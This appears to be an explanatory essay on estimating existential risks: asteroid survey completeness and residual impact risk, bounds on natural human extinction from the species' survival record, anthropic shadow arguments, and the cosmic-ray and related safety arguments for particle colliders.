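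The model's uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points for the 38.3% covers only the variation between ten runs, not the possibility that the assumed population is wrong. An earlier estimate from NEOWISE data was 20,500 asteroids larger than 100 metres, give or take 3,000. Even fewer would be larger than 140 metres, so the real catalogue would be more than 38.3% complete. Matching past discoveries doesn't fully confirm the assumed population, because a smaller population with a higher chance of discovery could produce similar numbers.

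Even the number of known asteroids above a given size is partly an estimate, because most telescopes measure brightness and not diameter. Astronomers convert one into the other with the formula

D = (1329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

where D is the diameter in kilometres, p is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, and H is the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance (a higher H means a fainter object). With the traditional assumption that p is 0.14, an asteroid with an H of 22 is about 140 metres wide. But p ranges from about 0.02 to 0.6, so the same asteroid could be anywhere from about 70 to 370 metres wide. The energy of an impact grows with the cube of the diameter, so the largest of these would carry more than 150 times as much energy as the smallest, at the same density and speed.

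NASA's August 2025 figures list 11,373 known near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres and about 14,000 still to find, which implies that 45% have been found. Part of the increase from 38% comes from more than two additional years of discoveries. In February 2026, however, NASA's planetary defence officer Kelly Fast still put the figure at about 40% of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). The number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes had reached 40,792 by then, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) *Newsletter February 2026* (2026). Most of them are smaller than 140 metres.

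### The Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor

Two new telescopes should find most of the undiscovered near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has a mirror about 8 metres wide and will scan the southern sky every few nights for ten years. In April 2026 the observatory announced that it had found more than 11,000 new asteroids in a month and a half of early observations. Only 33 of them were near-Earth objects, the largest about 500 metres wide, and none was a threat. The ten-year survey was due to begin later in 2026.

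The same observations included more than 80,000 known asteroids. A re-detection count would therefore suggest that the catalogue of all asteroids was about 88% complete, yet the observatory expects to triple the number of known asteroids. Known asteroids are easier to recognise because astronomers can predict where they will appear. To register a new one, Rubin's software must link at least two sightings a night from at least three nights within about two weeks.

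In *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*, Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025) simulated the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey and found that it would discover 72.4% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres. The observatory similarly expects the known share of these objects to rise from about 40% to around 70%. In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) cite Kurlander and colleagues for a ten-year figure of 53%, but in the original paper 53% is the share of Rubin's ten-year discoveries in this class that it would make in the first two years. Rubin would therefore find 38% of these objects in two years (53% of 72.4%), about the same share as all earlier surveys had found by the end of 2022.

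Rubin and the existing catalogue together should cover somewhat more than 72%, because the simulation behind Rubin's 72% starts from an empty catalogue. Many of the objects Rubin finds will be among the 40% already known, so the two percentages can't be added.

NEO Surveyor will observe from a point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but still give off heat, so the telescope's infrared camera should detect dark and bright ones almost equally well. Grav and colleagues expect it to find 66% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres in five years, which would bring the total to 76% when combined with those known at the end of 2022. For the asteroids whose orbits come closest to the Earth's, the combined figure is 82%. NASA JPL, which manages the mission, says it will launch no earlier than September 2027. NASA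 (2026) reported in October that development was continuing and that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

Some of these asteroids are hard for both Rubin and NEO Surveyor to find, because their long or steeply tilted orbits keep them far from the Earth, or outside the regions that the telescopes search most, for much of the time. The surveys' misses therefore aren't independent. If they were, and Rubin missed 28% of the asteroids while NEO Surveyor and the old catalogue together missed 24%, only about 7% would escape all of them, and the goal that Congress set for 2020 would be met in the early to mid-2030s. Kurlander and colleagues think the combined effort is likely to reach 90% only by the late 2030s.

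### Finding an impactor in time

A survey that finds 72% of asteroids in ten years may still miss one that arrives in the third year. Cheng and colleagues therefore simulated how often Rubin would find an asteroid before it hit the Earth. They took artificial near-Earth asteroids and shifted their timing so that each reached the Earth's orbit when the Earth was there. This produced 17,424 stand-ins for impactors. All came within about 6 million kilometres of the Earth, though not all would have hit it. The researchers spread the arrival dates evenly over the ten years of the survey.

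| Diameter | Simulated impactors | Found before impact | Found more than a year before | Median warning, if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 14,419 | 10.5% | 0.4% | 12 days |
| 20–50 m | 2,747 | 26.8% | 2.1% | 22 days |
| 50–140 m | 199 | 50.3% | 10.1% | 106 days |
| Over 140 m | 59 | 79.7% | 39.0% | 1,218 days |

The figures for the largest class come from only 59 objects, so the true share found could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. They also cover Rubin alone, but other surveys have already catalogued some of these asteroids, and more telescopes will be searching at the same time.

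Almost every simulated impactor passed through Rubin's field of view at some point. Most of the smallest ones it missed were too faint to detect. Of the missed impactors larger than 140 metres, however, the telescope had recorded about 83% at least once but did not identify them, because it had seen them on too few suitable nights for the software to link the sightings.

Observing more often would help with this problem. Cheng and colleagues also simulated a survey like the Argus Array, a planned group of telescopes that would photograph the whole visible sky about once a minute. The simulated survey found 61% of the largest impactors but fewer than 1% of those under 50 metres, because it can't detect objects as faint as Rubin can. It could still find some large asteroids whose detections Rubin had recorded but not linked, though often only weeks before impact.

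Even if a search finds an asteroid on a collision course, we may not be able to stop it. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid moon, and changed its orbit, which showed that deflection is possible in principle. But The Washington Times reports that no system is ready to deflect an asteroid. With only a few weeks' warning, people could do little more than evacuate the impact area.

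### The risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a search. If no known asteroid is on a collision course, a simple estimate for a given size of asteroid is the impact rate multiplied by the share of asteroids that size that surveys haven't found. Suppose that an asteroid larger than 1 kilometre hits the Earth every 500,000 years on average, and one larger than 140 metres every 20,000 years. These are round figures, close to those astronomers usually quote.

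Asteroids larger than 1 kilometre hit Earth on average once every 500,000 years, so before any search, the chance of an impact in a given century is 1 in 5,000. With 50 of about 924 still undiscovered, the residual risk is about 5.4% of that, or roughly 1 in 90,000. For asteroids larger than 140 metres, the chance falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 360, because surveys have yet to find 55% of them. It would fall to about 1 in 830 if surveys found 76% of them, and to 1 in 2,000 if they found 90%.

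The search lowers these risk estimates without deflecting any asteroids, because each asteroid found to be harmless is one fewer that might hit Earth. If astronomers found one that was going to hit, the estimated risk would rise, and the defender would need a spacecraft to deflect it.

The calculation also assumes that undiscovered asteroids are as likely to hit the Earth as known ones, which could be wrong in either direction. Some are hard to find because they rarely come near the Earth. Others, called Atens, cross the Earth's orbit but spend most of their time closer to the Sun. In the Known Object Model, surveys had found only about 40% of Atens between roughly 140 metres and 1 kilometre in size.

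The estimate of 1 in 90,000 per century probably overstates the residual risk of human extinction from asteroids. The asteroid that hit the Earth at the end of the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide and would have carried about 1,000 times as much energy as a 1-kilometre asteroid of the same density and speed. The undiscovered asteroids are probably much closer to 1 kilometre wide than to 10, because surveys find the largest ones most easily. The estimate also covers only asteroids, so it can't be used as the total rate of natural extinction.

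### What the catalogue doesn't cover

Long-period comets can take thousands or millions of years to orbit the Sun, and for nearly all of that time they are too far away for surveys to see. A comet that last came near the Sun before people had telescopes isn't in any catalogue, and astronomers might have only months or a few years to prepare after discovering it. The 38% excludes all comets, although Grav and colleagues put them at 5% to 15% of near-Earth objects. Interstellar objects pass through the solar system only once, so surveys can't find them on an earlier pass. Cheng and colleagues say impacts by such objects are much rarer than impacts by near-Earth asteroids.

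Surveys also miss most small asteroids. The one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 metres wide and released as much energy as 500,000 tons of TNT. Astronomers discovered four small asteroids shortly before they hit the Earth in 2024, but none in 2025, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026). ESA attributes the change to chance and notes that two of the three closest near misses ever detected were in 2025, both within 500 kilometres of the Earth's surface. Objects this small can damage a city but don't threaten humanity's survival.

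Telescopes on the ground also can't search the sky close to the Sun. Fewer than 0.2% of known near-Earth asteroids are Atiras, whose orbits lie entirely inside the Earth's. NEO Surveyor will look to within 45 degrees of the Sun and should find about 88% of Atiras larger than 140 metres. Surveys may have seen an asteroid elsewhere in the sky years before it approaches from the Sun's direction, so the danger is from those they haven't seen.

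Astronomers can rule out most impacts by catalogued asteroids over a limited period. An ESA text republished by SpaceWar explains that software checks every newly discovered near-Earth asteroid for possible impacts over at least the next century. Almost 2,000 of them have some chance of hitting the Earth in that time, but most are very small and the chance is typically far below 1%. But Grav and colleagues found in 2023 that astronomers had observed almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids for less than a week, too briefly to find them again except by rediscovering them.

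Even a well-measured orbit becomes less certain over time. Sunlight pushes an asteroid slightly, and a close pass by a planet can turn a small error in its calculated position into a very large one. Over millions of years, asteroids from farther out also move onto orbits near the Earth's. The surveys can therefore rule out impacts by particular asteroids for roughly the next century, and astronomers must keep observing to extend that period.

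## The human survival record: bounding natural risks nobody has listed

An asteroid catalogue covers only one natural hazard, and nobody can show that a list of all natural hazards is complete. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided the need for a list by reasoning from how long our species has existed, which is about 200,000 years. They concluded that the chance of natural extinction in any given year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

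### From years survived to a bound

Suppose that natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending humanity every year. The chance that humanity survives T years is then (1 − μ)^T, which for small μ is almost exactly e^(−μT). If μ were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million.

To get a bound, we decide how lucky we are willing to believe our ancestors were and solve for μ. If we reject any rate that would have given them less than a 10% chance of surviving, then:

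e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1

μ = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000

If we reject only rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, we replace 2.303 with ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and the bound rises to about 1 in 14,000. A record twice as long halves the bound, so it matters where the record starts.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound at 10% | Yearly bound at one in a million |
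|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the chance of surviving as long as we have if the rate is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is higher than that, which also depends on what we believed beforehand. Someone who thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 and one near zero were equally plausible should now favour the lower rate by 10 to 1. Someone who began 1,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate would still favour it by 100 to 1. For a rate of 1 in 14,000, our survival shifts the odds by a factor of a million, which would reverse almost any starting opinion.

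The bound covers unknown hazards because separate risks add up. If asteroids, eruptions and diseases have the rates μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃, the chance of surviving all three for T years is e^(−μ₁T) × e^(−μ₂T) × e^(−μ₃T), which equals e^(−(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃)T). The survival record therefore limits the total rate, which no single hazard can exceed. That total includes hazards nobody has thought of, provided they were present throughout those 200,000 years.

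This bound covers more risks but is less precise. A yearly chance of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, a much weaker bound than the roughly 1 in 90,000 for undiscovered asteroids larger than 1 kilometre. We would need a survival record of 230 million years, roughly as long as mammals have existed, to lower the bound to one in a million per century at the 10% level.

### Other species and older catastrophes

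Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the bound against the fossil record. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. The median survival time for hominin species, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Palaeontologists also count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. These figures are all consistent with a yearly extinction rate below 1 in 87,000.

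The bound from the genus *Homo* is less secure because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo* continued after *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* had died out. The highest mammal extinction rate also exceeds the bound of 1 in 870,000.

Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to contradicting the bound. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years. That rate is slightly below the loosest bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it is higher. It does exceed the tighter bound of 1 in 87,000, so if the estimate is right, the average eruption of this size probably has less than about a 1 in 5 chance of ending humanity.

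The largest volcanic eruption in the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out our ancestors. Others point out that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and that most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time.

### What survivors can see

All of these calculations face the objection that no species could find a record of its own extinction. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 planets, each has a species like ours and a 50% chance of a huge eruption during some period. A species has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. About 1,000 planets have one, and 100 of their species survive. The other 1,000 planets have none, and all their species survive. Of the 1,100 surviving species, only 100 find an eruption in their past, so the frequency among survivors is 1 in 11, although the true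 chance was 1 in 2.

The probabilities in this example come from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The title refers to catastrophes that observers can't find in their own past because such events would have left no later observers. In their example the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from history. The deadlier the event, the larger the gap, and for events that would certainly end humanity they say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Extinction is such an event by definition, so on their view any living human must find that the past 200,000 years contain no human extinction.

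This selection effect distorts some kinds of evidence more than others. Ćirković and colleagues apply it to hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters or volcanic ash. Telescope counts of asteroids, or of exploding stars in other galaxies, largely avoid it. The extinction rates of other mammals should also be less affected, since our existence doesn't depend on their survival. But those mammals shared a planet with our ancestors, so their record also lacks any event that would have killed everything.

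Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this objection. They assumed that early humans had to take a step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past, and they counted only histories in which humans took that step before dying out. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small. Even if the step would typically take billions of years, the 10% bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the stricter bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

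The correction is so small because, when extinction rates are high, the species that survive long enough to develop science tend to be those that develop it early. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, a species that develops science will usually have done so within a few thousand years, and its scientists would look back on a short past. Humanity's past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against high extinction rates.

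This reasoning fails if science can't develop early. If science always takes 200,000 years to develop, every species that looks back finds at least that much history, and in this model the record contains no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed schedule is implausible. A species facing a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would need the 1-in-500-million luck calculated above (they give 1 in 200 million), and they ask why a species that lucky couldn't have developed science early instead. They also note that modern human behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. That is a difference of more than 100,000 years, though in the timing of art and tools rather than of the ability to date fossils.

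### The case against the anthropic shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jack, a human, and Jill, a Martian living at the same time whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, while Jack could not. But both know the same facts about Earth's history, and nobody would object if Jill took Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to conclude anything different, because his conclusion should depend on the evidence he has, not on whether he could have had other evidence.

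This can look inconsistent with the 2,000 planets, where survivors do see too few eruptions. But suppose a species has lived through 11 such periods with one eruption, and is comparing two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Given that the species survived, finding only one eruption favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, because species that survive a dangerous history have usually had few eruptions. But surviving all 11 periods was about 280 times as likely under the lower chance. Together, the two effects favour 1 in 11 by 72 to 1, the same ratio the species would get by ignoring the selection effect. In Thomas's view, Ćirković and colleagues count only the first effect.

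Thomas makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. In their correction, they take it for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, although that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, the likelihood is again e^(−μT), multiplied by the chance that science develops within 200,000 years if humanity survives. That chance doesn't depend on μ, so he recovers the original bounds, even if science always takes 200,000 years.

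*Against Anthropic Shadow* imagines a planet where each catastrophe has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green, a harmless stand-in for extinction. People who still see a blue sky after a long time have ordinary evidence that such changes are rare, since they would have been alive to see a green one. The dispute is over whether the same reasoning holds if the change would kill every possible witness instead of turning the sky green.

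Defenders of the anthropic shadow can still reply that the universe may contain a vast number of planets. Even if nearly all of them lose their inhabitants, a few will keep theirs by luck, and people there will look back on a long, safe past. If such people exist whether the universe is safe or dangerous, being one of them seems to be little evidence that it is safe. But we also know that Earth in particular survived, which was far less likely in a dangerous universe. Whether this more specific fact is the right one to use depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Thomas's answer relies on a principle he defended in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), that one should usually match one's confidence to the known chances. He acknowledges that his use of it here is controversial.

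The practical difference for the survival bound is often small. The constant-rate correction weakens the bound by less than a factor of two. To avoid distortion from the selection effect, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) bases its limit on cosmic catastrophes on how late the Earth formed in the history of the universe. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Thomas reports that this method gives an average interval between catastrophes of at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, while a direct calculation from survival gives 4.5 billion. The dispute matters much more to someone who believes both that observers need a nearly fixed time to appear and that our existence is no evidence of safety.

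### Has the risk changed?

Even an undistorted record bounds today's risk only if that risk is no higher than it used to be. If the yearly chance varied, the formula limits only its average over the whole record, which could hide a recent increase. Palaeontologists find that a constant rate describes the survival of many groups of species well, but it fits the survival of states badly. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach*, describes data in which states' age at collapse peaks at around 200 years, with fewer early collapses than a constant rate predicts.

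Natural pandemics are the clearest case where the rate may have changed. *Are We Entering a New Age of Pandemics?* (Kenny, 2021) explains that early farming supported 10 to 20 times as many people per square mile as nomadic life. Cities and trade then let infections reach more people. If a natural disease could threaten the whole species only after farming began, the relevant record is about 10,000 years long, and the 10% bound for disease is 1 in 4,300 per year. If only the 70 or so years of mass air travel count, the bound is 1 in 30 per year, which rules out very little.

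Those shorter records discard too much, because they treat earlier survival as irrelevant. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest asking how much modern conditions would need to have raised the risk. The claim that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity is demanding, though not impossible, because it requires modern conditions to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, using their most cautious bound, or by 870, using the bound from the genus *Homo*.

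Travel may also reduce the danger. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a University of Oxford model in which milder infections spread between populations and make them more resistant to deadlier ones. Medicine and sanitation have greatly reduced deaths from infectious disease over the past two centuries. People also live in almost every environment on Earth, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all of them to cause extinction. But a solar storm that hunter-gatherers would hardly have noticed could now damage the power grids that billions of people depend on for water and food.

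The past is a poor guide to how large these changes are. A prehistoric plague could have killed most of a region's people and left little trace. Evidence of early disease comes largely from skeletons, which Houldcroft (2023), in *Infectious disease in the Pleistocene*, notes survive unevenly and are hard to diagnose. The lack of known giant pandemics is therefore weak evidence that they were rare, and estimates of how often a disease nearly ended humanity are very uncertain. The bound on extinction is unaffected, because we know that humanity survived.

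A world can also be fragile in a way that no past event has tested. *A pin and a balloon*, an essay that accepts the anthropic shadow, gives the example of a climate that tips into runaway change after 4 °C of rapid warming rather than 40 °C. The point holds without the anthropic shadow, because a planet that has never warmed that fast would have no record of runaway change under either threshold.

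### Lesser disasters and threats made by people

The survival record shows only that some people always survived, so it can't rule out a disaster that kills half of humanity or ends industrial civilisation. *Estimated future mortality from pathogens of epidemic and pandemic potential* (2023) puts the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, several hundred times the highest bound on the yearly chance of extinction. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), from a research project at the University of Leeds, criticises this kind of modelling for giving severe pandemics unrealistically high probabilities. The survival record can't settle that disagreement because it is compatible with both views.

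The survival record also sets no useful limit on threats that people have only recently created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the same calculation gives a 10% bound of 1 in 35 per year for extinction by nuclear war, which would allow a chance of more than 90% over a century. The record for engineered diseases is even shorter, so researchers have to rely on judgement. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The survival record does provide a check on the estimate for natural pandemics. That estimate is about half of what the 1-in-87,000 bound allows over the same period for all natural hazards combined, but nearly five times what the bound from the genus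 *Homo* allows.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made threats are probably greater than natural ones, and give the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, the chance of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But they chose the most dangerous year on record, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption. Averaged over the 80 years since 1945, the same risk is about 1 in 240,000 per year, which is between the bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000.

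## Particle colliders: excluding a new hazard by what nature has already done

Particle colliders are too recent for humanity's survival so far to put an upper limit on their risk, but similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and crosses them, so that some particles hit each other head-on. Before two colliders started up, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, where physicists planned to collide gold nuclei. The other was the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which mainly collides protons.

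According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history, one of these fears began with an attempt to reassure people. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek replied to a letter in *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC. He dismissed that danger but added that the machine might produce "strangelets", and although he thought a disaster implausible, the press took up the question. Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed three hazards, as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*:

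- A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable one with a negative charge could absorb nucleus after nucleus until it had converted the whole Earth.
- Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough disturbance might then create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
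- A microscopic black hole, if it didn't evaporate, might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some have far more energy than any accelerator can provide. If a dangerous reaction depends only on which particles collide and at what energy, cosmic rays should have set it off long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, against the concern that accelerators could trigger vacuum decay.

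To compare the two kinds of collision, physicists have to allow for the fact that a cosmic ray hits something almost at rest. Most of its energy then goes into carrying the debris forward, and only the remainder can create new particles. To match a collider in which two protons meet with a total energy E_c, a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about

E = E_c² / 2m

where m is the mass of a proton expressed as energy, or 0.00094 TeV. (A TeV is a trillion electronvolts.) The LHC's design energy is 14 TeV, so the cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV. The most energetic ones observed have about 1,000 times as much.

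Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated how often cosmic rays have already produced collisions as energetic as the LHC's in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the report of CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group. They expected about 10^17 proton collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned lifetime. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with enough energy have hit the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10^31 programmes.

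The formula used for human extinction can turn these counts into bounds. If one LHC programme has a chance q of destroying the body where it takes place, and that body has survived K programmes, the 10% bound on q is 2.3/K. The Earth's survival gives a bound of only about 1 in 43,000, and the Sun's gives about 1 in 430 million. Both bounds are also vulnerable to the selection effect.

Other stars largely avoid that problem, but astronomers haven't checked every star, so the figure of 10^31 overstates the evidence against a hazard that destroys one star at a time. They would still notice a high rate of destruction. If q were one in a billion, about 63% of stars like the Sun would be destroyed before reaching the Sun's present age.

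For vacuum decay, every collision counts, because a single bubble would eventually have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues updated Hut and Rees's estimate and found about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC was expected to make 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay is bounded by the ratio, 2 × 10^−36. They estimate that counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold weakens the bound to 2 × 10^−26. The selection effect applies in full here, since any observer must live where no bubble has arrived.

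### Debris that stays in the Earth

The main objection to the cosmic-ray argument is that a collider may produce slower debris. The forward motions of its two beams roughly cancel, so some of the debris may move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth or the Moon, the debris continues at nearly the speed of light. A dangerous object created this way might break up or fly out the other side, in which case the survival of the Earth and the Moon would not be evidence that a slow object of the same kind is harmless.

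For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked mainly at the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. About 2 × 10^22 collisions between iron nuclei have happened there at RHIC's energy or above, without turning the Moon into strange matter. But if collisions produced only strangelets that moved with the centre of the debris, the lunar soil would break them all up. Jaffe and colleagues considered that assumption unrealistic but admitted that it would make the Moon's survival useless as evidence.

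Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the debris is slow. Newly forming stars would sweep up any strangelets, which would convert the stars into strange matter in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such strangelets must be extremely rare or absent. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest near a collider but would decay in space long before it reached a star.

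Jaffe and colleagues therefore relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, their most stable charge to be negative, and a collision to be able to make them. They considered each of these unlikely, especially the last, because making such a lump in a collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. By 2008 there were also measurements from RHIC, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the mix of particles it produced matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would produce, and that the LHC should be even less likely to produce strangelets.

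The safety argument about black holes changed more. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision was at least 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind such reassurances. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that a 2003 CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should evaporate. Almost all physicists expect this to happen, but as of 2008 nobody had observed it directly.

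Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that Hawking radiation fails and worked out what would follow:

1. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Electric forces would slow them down, so the Earth would stop those with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Since cosmic rays would have filled both with such black holes, and both still exist, charged ones can't be dangerous.
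2. A black hole that lost its charge would fly through the Earth and the Sun. A white dwarf, a burnt-out star with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, is dense enough to stop it in the scenarios that could threaten the Earth. Even on pessimistic assumptions, cosmic rays would leave more than 5,000 black holes in a suitable white dwarf over 10 million years. They would then consume the star within about 80 million years at most. But some suitable white dwarfs, such as WD1236-495, are at least a billion years old.
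3. If space-time has eight or more dimensions in total, the fastest black holes could escape even from white dwarfs. In that case, however, a black hole inside the Earth would need around 100 billion years to grow dangerous, and the Sun will burn out long before then.

The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, growth inside the Earth is too slow to matter. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs should already have disappeared. These ranges overlap, so the second and third steps together cover every case.

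Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide further evidence, including for eight or more dimensions. Unlike white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, however, they have strong fields that reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano had to consider collisions on companion stars, or neutrinos, which magnetic fields don't affect. They acknowledged that this evidence would fail if cosmic rays consisted mostly of heavy nuclei and energetic neutrinos were absent or behaved unusually.

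### Using the date of the Earth's formation

The survival of distant stars can't remove the selection effect for vacuum decay. A bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us along with the first light from it, so nobody could observe one from a safe distance.

Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that frequent vacuum decay would leave most observers on planets that formed earlier than ours. Suppose vacuum decay destroys any given region of space once every τ years on average. A region's chance of surviving until t years after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If τ were 1 billion years, a region would have about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 5 billion years, but only about 1 in 9,000 of lasting the 9.1 billion years until the Earth formed. Combining this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is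 more than 1.1 billion years.

They rounded this to a natural risk of at most one in a billion per year. They combined this with the RHIC review's claim that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, and concluded that the collider risk was at most 10^−12 per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent found an error in the original version, which applied the argument to all planet-destroying catastrophes. He explained in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a black hole can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, planets that form late are as likely to reach a given age as planets that form early, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the risk. The argument still applies to vacuum decay, which also destroys places where planets would have formed later.

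The revised version acknowledges Kent and uses the date only for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, it relies on the survival of the other planets for 4.6 billion years and the existence of very old stars. Kent also pointed out that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10 under the RHIC reviewers' most cautious assumptions. The bound would then be 10^−10 per year. For vacuum decay alone, the factor is much larger because natural collisions far outnumber RHIC's.

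### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised the RHIC reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, for calling their bounds on the risk reassuring without asking how small the risk needed to be. In their first version, they wrote that the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error" even on assumptions that gave a bound of only about 1 in 10,000. After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and said they wouldn't try to decide what risk was acceptable. They also refined the calculation, which tightened that bound to 1 in 100,000.

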